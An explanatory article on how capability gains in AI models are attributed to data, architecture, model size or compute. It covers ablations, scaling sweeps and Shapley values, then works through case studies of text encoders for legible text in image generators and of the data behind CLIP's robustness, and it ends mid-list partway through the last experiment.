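# Attributing AI Capability Gains to Data, Architecture, Model Size or Compute

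## What it means to attribute a capability, and how it is tested

Attributing a capability means identifying what made an AI model able to do more than its predecessor, and preferably estimating how much of the gain came from that cause. Attribution matters most after a capability jump, a rise in what models can do that is large or sudden compared with the earlier trend. Forecasters need it because a trend lasts only as long as whatever drives it, and data, computing power and research ideas may run short at different times. Regulators need it because a rule aimed at one input becomes less effective if the gains come from somewhere else.

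A capability gain can have several possible causes. Developers may have trained on better data or more of it. They may have changed the architecture, which is what each part of a neural network computes and how the parts connect. They may have enlarged the whole network or a single component, such as an image generator's text encoder, which turns the written prompt into numbers the image model can use. They may have increased training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Or they may have changed post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

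A new model usually differs from the old one in several of these ways at once. If a developer doubles the size of the network and cleans up the data for the same release, each change is a confounder for the other, meaning that it happened at the same time and could itself explain the gain.

### Counting training compute

Compute is an odd member of the list, because nobody adds it directly. A developer spends compute by training a larger network or by training on more text, and a simple rule connects the three:

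training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the words and word fragments into which software cuts the text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that making a prediction takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a network with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

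The rule slightly underestimates compute. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a more detailed count for three of Meta's Llama 2 models is 1.12 to 1.20 times higher. For networks that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count. Reinforcement learning needs extra terms because the model first has to generate the answers it trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds one pass through the network to generate each answer and one pass through a reference model for comparison. At 2 operations per parameter for each pass, this brings the total to about 10 operations per parameter per generated token.

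"More compute", "a bigger model" and "more data" are overlapping explanations. Attributing a gain to compute doesn't establish whether the extra parameters or the extra tokens caused it. Better data and better architecture are different because they can raise performance without more compute.

### Experiments, and what to do without them

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a system and measures the loss in performance. For example, a researcher might retrain a model without its data filter, keep everything else the same, and compare the scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a methods guide for engineers and computer scientists, also describes variants that add components to a baseline one at a time or replace a component with a simpler off-the-shelf one. A clean ablation supports a claim about how many points a component contributes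 on a particular benchmark, or standard test of models. It does not show whether the component would help on a different benchmark, or whether the components work independently of each other.

In a scaling sweep, researchers train a series of models, varying one quantity (parameters, data or compute) over a wide range. The error often falls along a nearly straight line when they plot it against compute on logarithmic axes, and they can extend the line to budgets they have not tried. Comparing a sweep of the old method with a sweep of the new one shows whether an improvement holds up as models grow. Parallel lines mean that the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget, while a steeper line for the new method means that the saving grows with scale. Extending the line is the weak point because such fits often rest on three to five models from one family, according to *Observational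 Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and they hold only for that family's way of scaling up.

A controlled comparison tests two or more systems that are trained alike except for one factor, such as the dataset or the architecture. Training them alike is difficult. A new component may add parameters, so a researcher has to choose between matching the systems' size and matching their compute. Identical settings can also be unfair, because a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) that suits the old design may work badly for the new one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore run the same search for a good learning rate separately for each design, but they concede that better settings may exist that nobody has found. The result of a controlled comparison thus depends partly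 on how well each design has been tuned.

Few organisations can afford to retrain a frontier model with one thing changed. Researchers can instead do an observational study, in which they record the training compute, capability and release date of published models and fit an equation (a regression) relating the three. They attribute improvement associated with more compute to compute, and improvement associated with later release dates, at equal compute, to better methods and data.

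Regressions on published models can include models far larger than most experimenters can train, but they have serious limitations. The research group Epoch AI, which has produced several such estimates, points out that companies often keep their training compute secret and that benchmarks saturate too quickly to cover a long period. A simple version of the regression also wrongly assumes that every company has equally good methods on a given date. If the companies with the best methods also buy the most compute, the regression can attribute gains from better methods to compute, or the reverse. Published models also cannot show how an old design would have performed with ten times the compute and the training techniques of its day, because nobody trained one that way.

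### When two changes interact

Suppose a model scores 40 points on a benchmark at baseline, 45 with either change A or change B alone, and 70 with both. A might be a larger network and B a larger dataset, each of little use without the other. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether another is present, so the separate effects do not add up to the joint effect.

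The share of the 30-point gain attributed to A depends on how it is measured. Adding A to the baseline raises the score by 5 points, while removing A from the full system lowers it by 25. A third option is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages a change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be added. A contributes 5 points if added first and 25 if added second, so its Shapley value is 15. The numbers for B are the same.

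| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum (actual gain: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one change to the baseline | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Remove one change from the full system | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The Shapley values in the bottom row add up to the total gain because Shapley designed the method that way, which is no evidence that the gain has separate parts. Epoch AI has used these values to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. In the example here, adding A to the old system gains 5 points, dropping A from the new one loses 25, and the Shapley value of 15 is an average of the two that matches neither experiment. None of these is simply A's true share. A fuller description would be that A alone brings 5 points, B alone brings 5, and the remaining 20 come from combining them.

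The problem is much older than AI. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

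Interactions can also run the other way. Suppose two data filters remove mostly the same bad data, so that either alone raises the score from 40 to 65 and both together raise it to 70. Removing either one then lowers the score by only 5 points, and a careless reader of the two ablations would conclude that neither filter matters much. Changes designed to fit together produce the opposite error. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in the Model T. Someone who replaced the modern car's parts with Model T parts one at a time, then added up the losses in performance, would overestimate how much progress the modern parts represent together.

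The remedy is to test every combination of changes, as *HyperSHAP* (2025) does to credit individual training settings. Two changes need only four runs, but ten need 1,024, which is impractical when a single run is expensive.

### Units for a gain

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test represent different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express such gains in terms of training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. Suppose the old recipe scores 60 with 10²² FLOP, and the new recipe scores 68 with the same compute. If the old recipe would need 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 68, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

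That gain of 5 applies to one benchmark and one family of models. Teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as five times the compute would, but do nothing for its history, whereas five times the compute would probably help with both. The gain can also change with the amount of compute at which it is measured, in which case it is called scale-dependent. It also depends on the target. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with a little more compute, so the new method looks minor. Old methods may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or may level off below it, in which case the gain has no finite value.

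Researchers also use compute to measure algorithmic progress, which they define as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that requirement fell threefold each year, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. Most estimates include gains from better data, so despite the name, they don't isolate improvements in algorithms.

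Attributing a capability gain requires some measure of performance. The most basic one for language models is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of its training (held-out text), before any post-training. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 8, and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. A fall in loss from 2.08 to 1.95 lowers perplexity from 8 to about 7.

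Pretraining directly minimises loss, which falls fairly regularly as compute grows. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, use this regularity as part of their case for treating compute as a proxy for capability, and some laws now use compute this way. They add that compute is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Another drawback of loss for attribution is that it depends on the text chosen for the test and on how software splits that text into tokens. A researcher comparing two training datasets has to choose which text to test on, and each model will tend to do better on text that resembles its training data.

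For what models can do after post-training, researchers mostly turn to benchmarks, and the broadest summary of those is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes by combining many of them. Epoch AI's documentation puts the number at 41. The statistical model comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work that Google DeepMind funded. It gives every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it predicts

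score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer fits all the values at once, choosing those that best match the known scores. Overlap is what makes this possible: if one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test links the two.

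According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, Epoch AI also rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and takes each model's best result across settings such as the amount of thinking allowed. The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks.

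Raw benchmark points mislead because scores follow an S-curve. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index gains 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%. A model that moves from 170 to 180 gains only 3, from 95% to 98%. Two unrelated changes can therefore seem to interact only because the first moves the model to the steep part of the curve.

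The index is useful for attribution because it is calculated without training compute or release dates, so a researcher can relate it to both without circular reasoning. Its main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. A specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and a developer who trains towards the benchmarks can raise a model's score above what its ability warrants.

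### What caused the gain, and what would repeat it

People who ask what made a model better often don't say whether they want to know what caused this particular gain or what would produce it again in a different system or at a larger scale. In the first example, where A and B have a joint score of 70, the company that built the full system can truthfully report that removing A lowers the score by 25 points. A competitor that reads the report and adds A to a model without B will gain 5 points.

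Lewontin found the same confusion in arguments about heredity. Differences in a trait may be entirely genetic within a population, yet a simple change in the environment may still alter the trait completely, because the estimate of genetic influence describes only the genes and environments present in that population. Regressions over published models have the same limitation. If every model in the dataset uses the same architecture, architecture explains none of the differences between them, even though removing it might ruin the performance of every model.

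Size raises the same difficulty for experiments. An ablation result that is correct for a small network may not hold for one a thousand times larger. A sweep across sizes reduces this risk, but only for the family of models and range of sizes tested. To predict how a change will affect next year's models, a researcher would want it tested in several different systems and at several sizes. At the largest sizes, usually only the companies that train the models can run the test.

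## Legible text in generated images: the size of the text encoder

In 2022, image generators could produce a convincing street scene but usually garbled the words on the shop signs. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (Liu, Garrette et al., 2022) quotes the makers of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, two leading generators of the time, acknowledging this problem. Generators have since become much better at writing words and following long prompts. A common explanation is that developers gave them bigger text encoders.

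The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and an image network uses these lists to generate the picture. In a diffusion model, the image network starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left.

The case for big text encoders goes back to Imagen, a diffusion model from Google. Most earlier generators used encoders trained on images and their captions. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) instead used the 4.6-billion-parameter encoder from T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. They froze the encoder, so only the image network changed during training. They concluded that enlarging the encoder improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image network did.

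### Imagen's two sweeps

That conclusion rests on two scaling sweeps. In one, Saharia and colleagues trained an image network of 300 million parameters with each of five sizes of T5, from Small to XXL. In the other, they varied the size of the image network, a U-Net, from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Quality rose in both sweeps, but it rose more when they increased the size of T5.

The encoder sweep also covered a much wider range of sizes. Counting whole T5 models, it ran from 60 million parameters (Small) to 11 billion (XXL), or about seven and a half doublings. The U-Net sweep covered fewer than three, so the encoder's bigger total gain doesn't show that doubling the encoder helps more than doubling the U-Net. The U-Nets in the sweep also trained for only 400,000 steps, compared with 2.5 million for the finished Imagen, and a large network may need the longer run to show its advantage.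 Each sweep varied only one part, so neither could reveal an interaction between the encoder and the U-Net.

Changing the encoder's size also changes other things. T5-Small describes each token to the image network with 512 numbers, while T5-XXL uses 4,096. T5-XXL also took more compute to train, if both sizes saw the same amount of text. Developers can run a frozen encoder once over all their captions and store the results, so a bigger encoder adds little to the compute needed to train the image network. That is a good reason to enlarge the encoder, even if doubling the U-Net would help just as much.

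The bigger problem is that Saharia and colleagues scored the sweeps on ordinary photo captions with two automatic measures, neither of which checks spelling. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). The CLIP score uses a separate model, CLIP, to measure how well a picture matches its caption. By these measures, T5-XXL did no better than CLIP's own text encoder, which is much smaller. But when people compared pictures for 200 harder prompts, they preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL for matching the prompt in all 11 categories, one of which asks for quoted text.

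So the measures used in both size sweeps missed a difference that people could see. The human test can't isolate the effect of size, because it compared T5-XXL with CLIP's encoder, which also differs in training data and training method. Raters never compared images made with T5-Small and T5-XXL side by side.

The CLIP score can even err in the other direction. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained one model on a billion unfiltered images and another on a cleaned quarter of them. The model trained on the unfiltered images got the higher CLIP score. They traced this to memes in the unfiltered data, which led the model to put more meme-style writing on its pictures, something the score tends to reward.

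### Parti: the whole model grows

Another Google team, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), produced legible text with a different method. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* describes their model, Parti, which represents a picture as 1,024 image tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts text. They trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Legible text appeared as the model grew to 20 billion parameters, and the published samples include the word "PEACE" painted on a wall.

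Parti did not use a large off-the-shelf language encoder. In the 20-billion-parameter version, 16 of the 80 layers are in the encoder and the rest are in the decoder, which produces the image tokens. Yu and colleagues tried training the encoder on text before the main training. At 3 billion parameters, this improved the image-training loss only marginally, and the encoder lost some of its general language ability during the main training.

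This is only weak evidence against Imagen's explanation, because a misspelt word might barely change a loss averaged over a thousand image tokens. Parti's sweep can't isolate a cause either, because the encoder, decoder and training compute all grew together.

### Encoders that cannot see letters

Liu and colleagues proposed that an encoder's size matters less than whether its input shows how words are spelt. Before T5 processes a prompt, its software usually replaces a common word with a single ID number. The input then doesn't show which letters "stomach" contains, and a generator with a T5-XXL encoder misspelt that word in every sample. Such an encoder can infer spellings only from its training text, perhaps from pronunciation guides, typos or alphabetical lists. ByT5, a relative of T5, takes in the raw bytes of the text, which in English means one byte per letter, so its input includes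 the spelling.

They first tested the encoders without any pictures. They froze each encoder, trained the rest of the language model to spell words, and then tested it on words it had not practised. On the most common 1% of English words, T5-Base spelled 14% correctly, T5-XL 50% and T5-XXL 66%. ByT5-Base, with 300 million parameters, spelled 97% correctly. A language model that reads tokens can catch up if it is much larger. PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, achieved near-perfect English spelling.

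Enlarging T5 might help an image generator render legible text because, judging by these numbers, a larger T5 has inferred the spellings of more words. But this is an inefficient way to get spellings, since an encoder that takes letters as input can be far smaller.

Liu and colleagues then trained five image generators on the same data for the same 500,000 steps, changing only the encoder. For each of 500 words, they had every generator make four pictures of a sign bearing the word, then checked the results with text-recognition software. The generators with byte-level input beat those with T5 alone by more than 25 percentage points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest. ByT5-XL beat T5-XXL despite being 43% smaller.

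In its summary, the paper reports a rise from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. The 19-point gain on common words is too small to come from the matched comparison, but it fits a comparison with a second baseline, a version of Imagen that had trained 6.6 times as long and still scored lower.

The generators also made different kinds of mistakes. The T5 generators sometimes gave irregular verbs a regular ending, such as "fighted" for "fought", which the generators with byte-level input never did. The T5 generators also got at least 10% of the most common words wrong in all four pictures. ByT5's errors were more sporadic, usually a dropped or merged letter. Liu and colleagues attributed them to the image network's trouble with shaping and placing letters, which a better encoder wouldn't fix.

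On general prompts, raters judged that T5-XXL followed the prompt better than the byte-level ByT5 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause was an untuned setting or ByT5's training data, which covered over 100 languages and contained about 70 times less English. They could only use ready-made encoders, so they could not separate the effect of seeing letters from that of multilingual training. But multilingual training should make English spelling worse if it has any effect, so it is unlikely to explain ByT5's gain in spelling.

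The most convincing result comes from a hybrid that joined T5-XXL to a small ByT5. Adding ByT5 greatly improved spelling, and the model followed general prompts about as well as it did with T5-XXL alone. The addition enlarged the encoder by only 4.8%, which is far too little for size to explain the better spelling.

A larger text encoder still helps when the encoder processes text letter by letter. In *Glyph-ByT5* (2024), Liu, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5 on pairs of text and pictures of that text, so that it would learn what letters look like as well as which ones a word contains. The paper's ablations show gains from both more of these pairs and a larger encoder.

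### Taking the large encoder out of a finished model

Stable Diffusion 3, which Stability AI described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), allows a more direct test of what T5-XXL contributes. The model has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family plus T5-XXL. During training, the developers switched each one off at random 46.3% of the time, so the image network learned to work with any combination. They could then replace T5-XXL's output with zeros in the finished model without giving the image network an input absent from its training.

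Raters compared pictures made with and without T5, the largest text encoder. If T5 made no difference, the version without it would win half the time. It won 50% of comparisons on looks, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on written text. Comparing the pictures on looks alone would therefore have shown no benefit from T5.

This ablation removes T5-XXL completely, so it measures the value of having that encoder rather than of its size. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested size by replacing T5-XXL with smaller T5 encoders. They used FLUX.1-dev, an open generator from Black Forest Labs, and kept its image network fixed.

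A smaller T5 can't be plugged in directly, because FLUX is built to take the output of T5-XXL. Wang and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" network is trained to imitate a large "teacher". The obvious method, training the student to reproduce the teacher's output numbers, failed because the student produced the same output for "rat", "cat" and "man".

They had more success comparing the effects of the two encoders on the picture. At each training step:

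1. The teacher and the student both encode the same prompt.
2. FLUX takes one noisy picture and predicts how to clean it up, once with each encoding.
3. The squared difference between the two predictions is the student's error, and the training software adjusts the student to reduce it.
4. The teacher's version of the picture goes on to the next step, until the noise is gone.

The training prompts included 50,000 that asked for images containing writing, such as an animal holding up a sign. Wang and colleagues built these from the 5,000 most common English words and 500 short sentences, and held out 1,000 similar prompts for the test.

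| T5 encoder used with FLUX | Parameters (whole T5 model) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | Words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXL (teacher) | 11 billion | 22.36 | 31.30 | 59.3% |
| XL | 3 billion | 23.17 | 30.33 | 57.7% |
| Large | 770 million | 24.19 | 29.89 | 43.8% |
| Base | 220 million | 24.32 | 29.79 | 42.4% |
| Small | 60 million | 25.10 | 28.28 | 12.0% |

Replacing the XXL encoder with Base, which is fifty times smaller, worsens FID by 9% and the CLIP score by 5%, but reduces the share of correct words by more than a quarter. With Small, FID and the CLIP score are still within about 12% of the teacher's, but the share of correct words falls by four-fifths. Judged by FID and CLIP score alone, the encoder would seem hardly to matter.

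Wang and colleagues conclude that Base matches XXL in visual appeal and in understanding prompts. In their small user study, 20 people compared 15 pairs of pictures and called 82.7% of the comparisons a tie. But the conclusion about understanding prompts is generous, because the score on a test of whether objects have the requested shape drops from 57.2 with XXL to 43.5 with Base. Scores for placing objects correctly in space barely change.

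The writing scores may also overstate the students' ability. Unlike the teacher, the students were trained on the same sentence template and list of common words as the test used. A student could have learned the spelling of each word individually, in which case it would do worse on a surname or an unusual brand name.

### Needed for training, or needed for running

Black Forest Labs had trained FLUX's image network with T5-XXL, so the network had already learned to turn T5-XXL's encodings into pictures. The student then learned from T5-XXL, through that same image network, over 320,000 training steps. Because both the image network and the student depended on T5-XXL for their training, the table can't show that T5-XXL was unnecessary from the start, even for pictures without writing.

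The result does show that a much smaller encoder can hold most of what FLUX needs to run, which cuts the encoder's memory from 11 gigabytes to under 0.3. Nobody has published a test of whether FLUX would have turned out as well if its developers had used T5-Base from the start. That would require training the image network again with T5-Base, on the same data and with the same compute.

One of Wang and colleagues' ablations suggests that the teacher was essential. When they left the writing prompts out of the distillation, Base averaged under 3 on the writing test across letters, words and sentences. With those prompts included, it averaged 49. The student was the same size in both cases, so its ability to write must have come from distillation from T5-XXL on such prompts.

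The Stable Diffusion 3 test has a related limitation. It shows that the finished model relies on T5-XXL to render legible text, but not how well a model trained without T5 would do. That model might have learned to get more out of its CLIP encoders or to depend on something else.

Evidence about training has to come from generators trained from scratch with different encoders, as in Imagen's encoder sweep and the sign-writing experiments. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such comparison. The NVIDIA-led team trained 27 generators with 12 encoders, many of them modern chatbot-style language models, and kept the image network, the 46 million training pictures and the settings the same. The AI model GPT-4o scored how well each picture matched its prompt, from 0 to 1.

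Newer and larger language models were not always better text encoders. With the standard method, which uses only the last layer's output, Mistral-7B scored 0.675 and T5-XXL scored 0.741, although Mistral is the larger encoder. Averaging the outputs of all of Mistral's layers, after putting them on a common scale, raised its score to 0.769 without changing its size. T5-XXL gained almost nothing from the same treatment, so the value of averaging depends on the encoder.

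Size did help within a family, but unevenly. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the Qwen2 encoder's overall score from 0.655 to 0.683. Its score on prompts with words like "every" rose from 0.676 to 0.763, while its score on prompts with "not" or "without" stayed at 0.55. Gemma2 showed nearly the reverse when going from 2 to 9 billion parameters, with a large gain on negation and none on "every". With two sizes per family, it is hard to know how meaningful this difference is, but no single number for the effect of encoder size would describe both families. The test had no category for spelling, so it didn't directly measure text legibility.

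### The same encoder, different spelling

Wang and colleagues also ran the writing test from their distillation study on two other generators that use T5-XXL. PixArt-α got 1.3% of words right and Stable Diffusion 3 got 21.8%, compared with 59.3% for FLUX. Even with the Base student as its encoder, FLUX got 42.4%, about twice the score of Stable Diffusion 3, whose encoder is fifty times larger. Since all three generators were tested with T5-XXL, the differences between their scores with that encoder must come from the image network, the training data or the amount of training. The generators differ in too many ways to say which.

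Captions are one candidate. Li and colleagues at Amazon kept the encoder fixed and had a captioning model write extra descriptions of their 250 million training images, which raised the average number of nouns per image from 7.0 to 12.8. The score rose from 0.810 to 0.835 on a benchmark that checks a generated picture against its prompt by asking questions about the picture. They also found that the U-Net's design mattered at a given size, as a 2.4-billion-parameter U-Net from a newer generator clearly beat an older design widened to 2.2 billion. This is another reason to be cautious about Imagen's U-Net sweep, because the benefit of enlarging a network depends on which parts grow. Neither experiment measured how well the models write text in images.

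Accounts of particular systems tend to be more confident than this evidence allows. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a smaller generator, links Stable Diffusion 3's typography to its image network, in which information flows both ways between text and picture. *Generative Models* (2026), a general text, says that T5 captures "textual spelling rules". This overstates the encoder's ability, since it retains the spelling of only two-thirds of the most common English words. Both the network design and the encoder may well have helped. But Stability AI did not disclose the training data, so outsiders can't rule out that better pictures of text, or better captions for them, account for much of the improvement.

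Qwen-Image, a generator that Alibaba released in 2025, can render whole paragraphs in English and Chinese. Its technical report credits data for this ability, emphasising a pipeline for collecting, filtering and synthesising pictures that contain text, and a training schedule that moves from simple words to long passages. But Qwen-Image also has a 20-billion-parameter image network and takes its text encoder from a language model that can process images. Separating the effect of the data from the effects of the network and encoder would require training a second Qwen-Image without the special text data and otherwise the same.

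## CLIP's robustness to unfamiliar images: the data or the method

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, the image-recognition model behind the CLIP score in the previous section. It learned from 400 million images and their captions. CLIP was much better than earlier models at recognising objects in sketches, paintings and oddly composed photographs, but it wasn't clear whether the images or the new training method caused the improvement. Controlled comparisons have largely settled this question, which is rare for a capability jump.

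Ordinary image classifiers learn from pictures that people have sorted into a fixed set of classes. The standard collection is ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP instead has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. It is trained with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar lists for an image and its caption and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

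### Accuracy beyond the trend

Classifiers lose accuracy when the test images differ in source or style from the training images, a change researchers call a distribution shift. Several test sets measure this loss using ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2 has new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals, and ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles against random backgrounds. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

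Raw scores on these tests can mislead. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted score but loses nearly three times as many points. They evaluated 204 models and found that standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well, with most models close to a single trend line. They defined effective robustness as the distance above that line:

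effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the trend predicts from the standard test

ImageNet models typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. If a CLIP model scored 75% on ImageNet, it would get about 69% on ImageNetV2, compared with the 63% predicted by the trend for ImageNet models. This 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness.

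Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and reported that it closed up to 75% of the gap between standard and shifted accuracy across seven shifted tests. But when they fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image encodings using ImageNet's training set, standard accuracy rose by 9.2 points, shifted accuracy fell slightly, and the effective robustness almost disappeared. They did not determine what had made CLIP robust.

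### Five candidate causes

Radford and colleagues had found that architecture and model size didn't affect CLIP's robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five remaining possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of images it contains and their proportions), language supervision during training, the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

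They dismissed dataset size on the basis of earlier experiments. Taori and colleagues had trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of its size. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same trend line. This is weak evidence about datasets hundreds of times larger than ImageNet, where size might start to matter. A model in their collection that had trained on 300 million images is better evidence at that scale, and it still fell slightly below the line on ImageNetV2.

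To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed a dataset they could use to train models on the same images with or without captions. They built one, ImageNet-Captions, by tracing ImageNet photographs back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and retrieving their original titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered text for 463,622 images, and for 94% of them the text included the class name. They then trained one set of models on the captions with CLIP's method, and another on the class labels alone.

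| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Class labels | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Class labels | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Class labels | 100% | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

A fair comparison requires equal ImageNet accuracy. The caption model's 31.5% is about halfway between the accuracies of the two smaller label models, so a label model with that accuracy should score roughly 25% on ImageNetV2, 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The caption model does slightly worse on the first three and 2 points better on ObjectNet, so training on captions did not produce anything like CLIP's robustness.

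The comparison is imperfect because the caption models trained for 32 passes over the data and the label models for 90, and the two groups used different optimizers (the rules for adjusting the parameters). These differences probably explain some of the gap in accuracy, but such settings rarely move a model off the trend line. A more serious problem is that a model that gets 2.7% of sketches right has little room to show an advantage. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes that Fang and colleagues' models had low accuracy, and calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

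Fang and colleagues' next experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on this set is more robust than ImageNet models. They took a network that had learned from the YFCC images without their captions, and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using simple text matching to assign the labels. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for the CLIP model, and its effective robustness was similar.

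Together, these experiments cover all four combinations of narrow or varied images, with or without captions. Training on varied images produced robustness with or without captions, and adding captions to the narrow ImageNet images produced none. CLIP's robustness is therefore unlikely to have come mainly from an interaction between varied images and captions. Testing captions on ImageNet alone could not have ruled that out.

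Testing the prompts took less compute because it required no retraining. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred prompt variations on a trained CLIP model, including prompts padded with random words. Some increased effective robustness, but only by reducing accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing does equally badly on both tests.

To test whether the contrastive loss explains CLIP's robustness, they evaluated several models that had learned from ImageNet by contrasting images with other images. These had little or no effective robustness. CLIP contrasts images with text, so they ran a closer test by training a model with each caption replaced by a template containing only the class name. That model did slightly better than the label model on ImageNet, scoring 50.5%, but worse on all four shifted tests in the table.

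Fang and colleagues concluded that the remaining candidate, the training distribution, was almost entirely responsible for CLIP's robustness. They gave language an indirect role, because captions let a developer collect varied images without paying people to label them. This could matter a great deal to someone building another robust model, even though adding captions to a fixed set of images improves robustness little.

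### Which property of the data

Even if the data made CLIP robust, we still need to know which property of the data mattered. Fang and colleagues had compared only two training distributions, and they credited the greater diversity of the more robust one. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources and found that none was best on every test. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock worked best for sketches, and images from Reddit worked best for ObjectNet. Mixing two sources gave robustness between that of the two, even when the mixture was twice as large as either source. If diversity in general were responsible, the mixture should have been more robust than either source.

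Another possibility was that CLIP had already seen pictures very like the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, an open web collection that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. They tested the effect of similar images by removing them:

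1. They cut LAION-400M to about 200 million images by dropping redundant ones, and added ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using an existing CLIP model to measure similarity.
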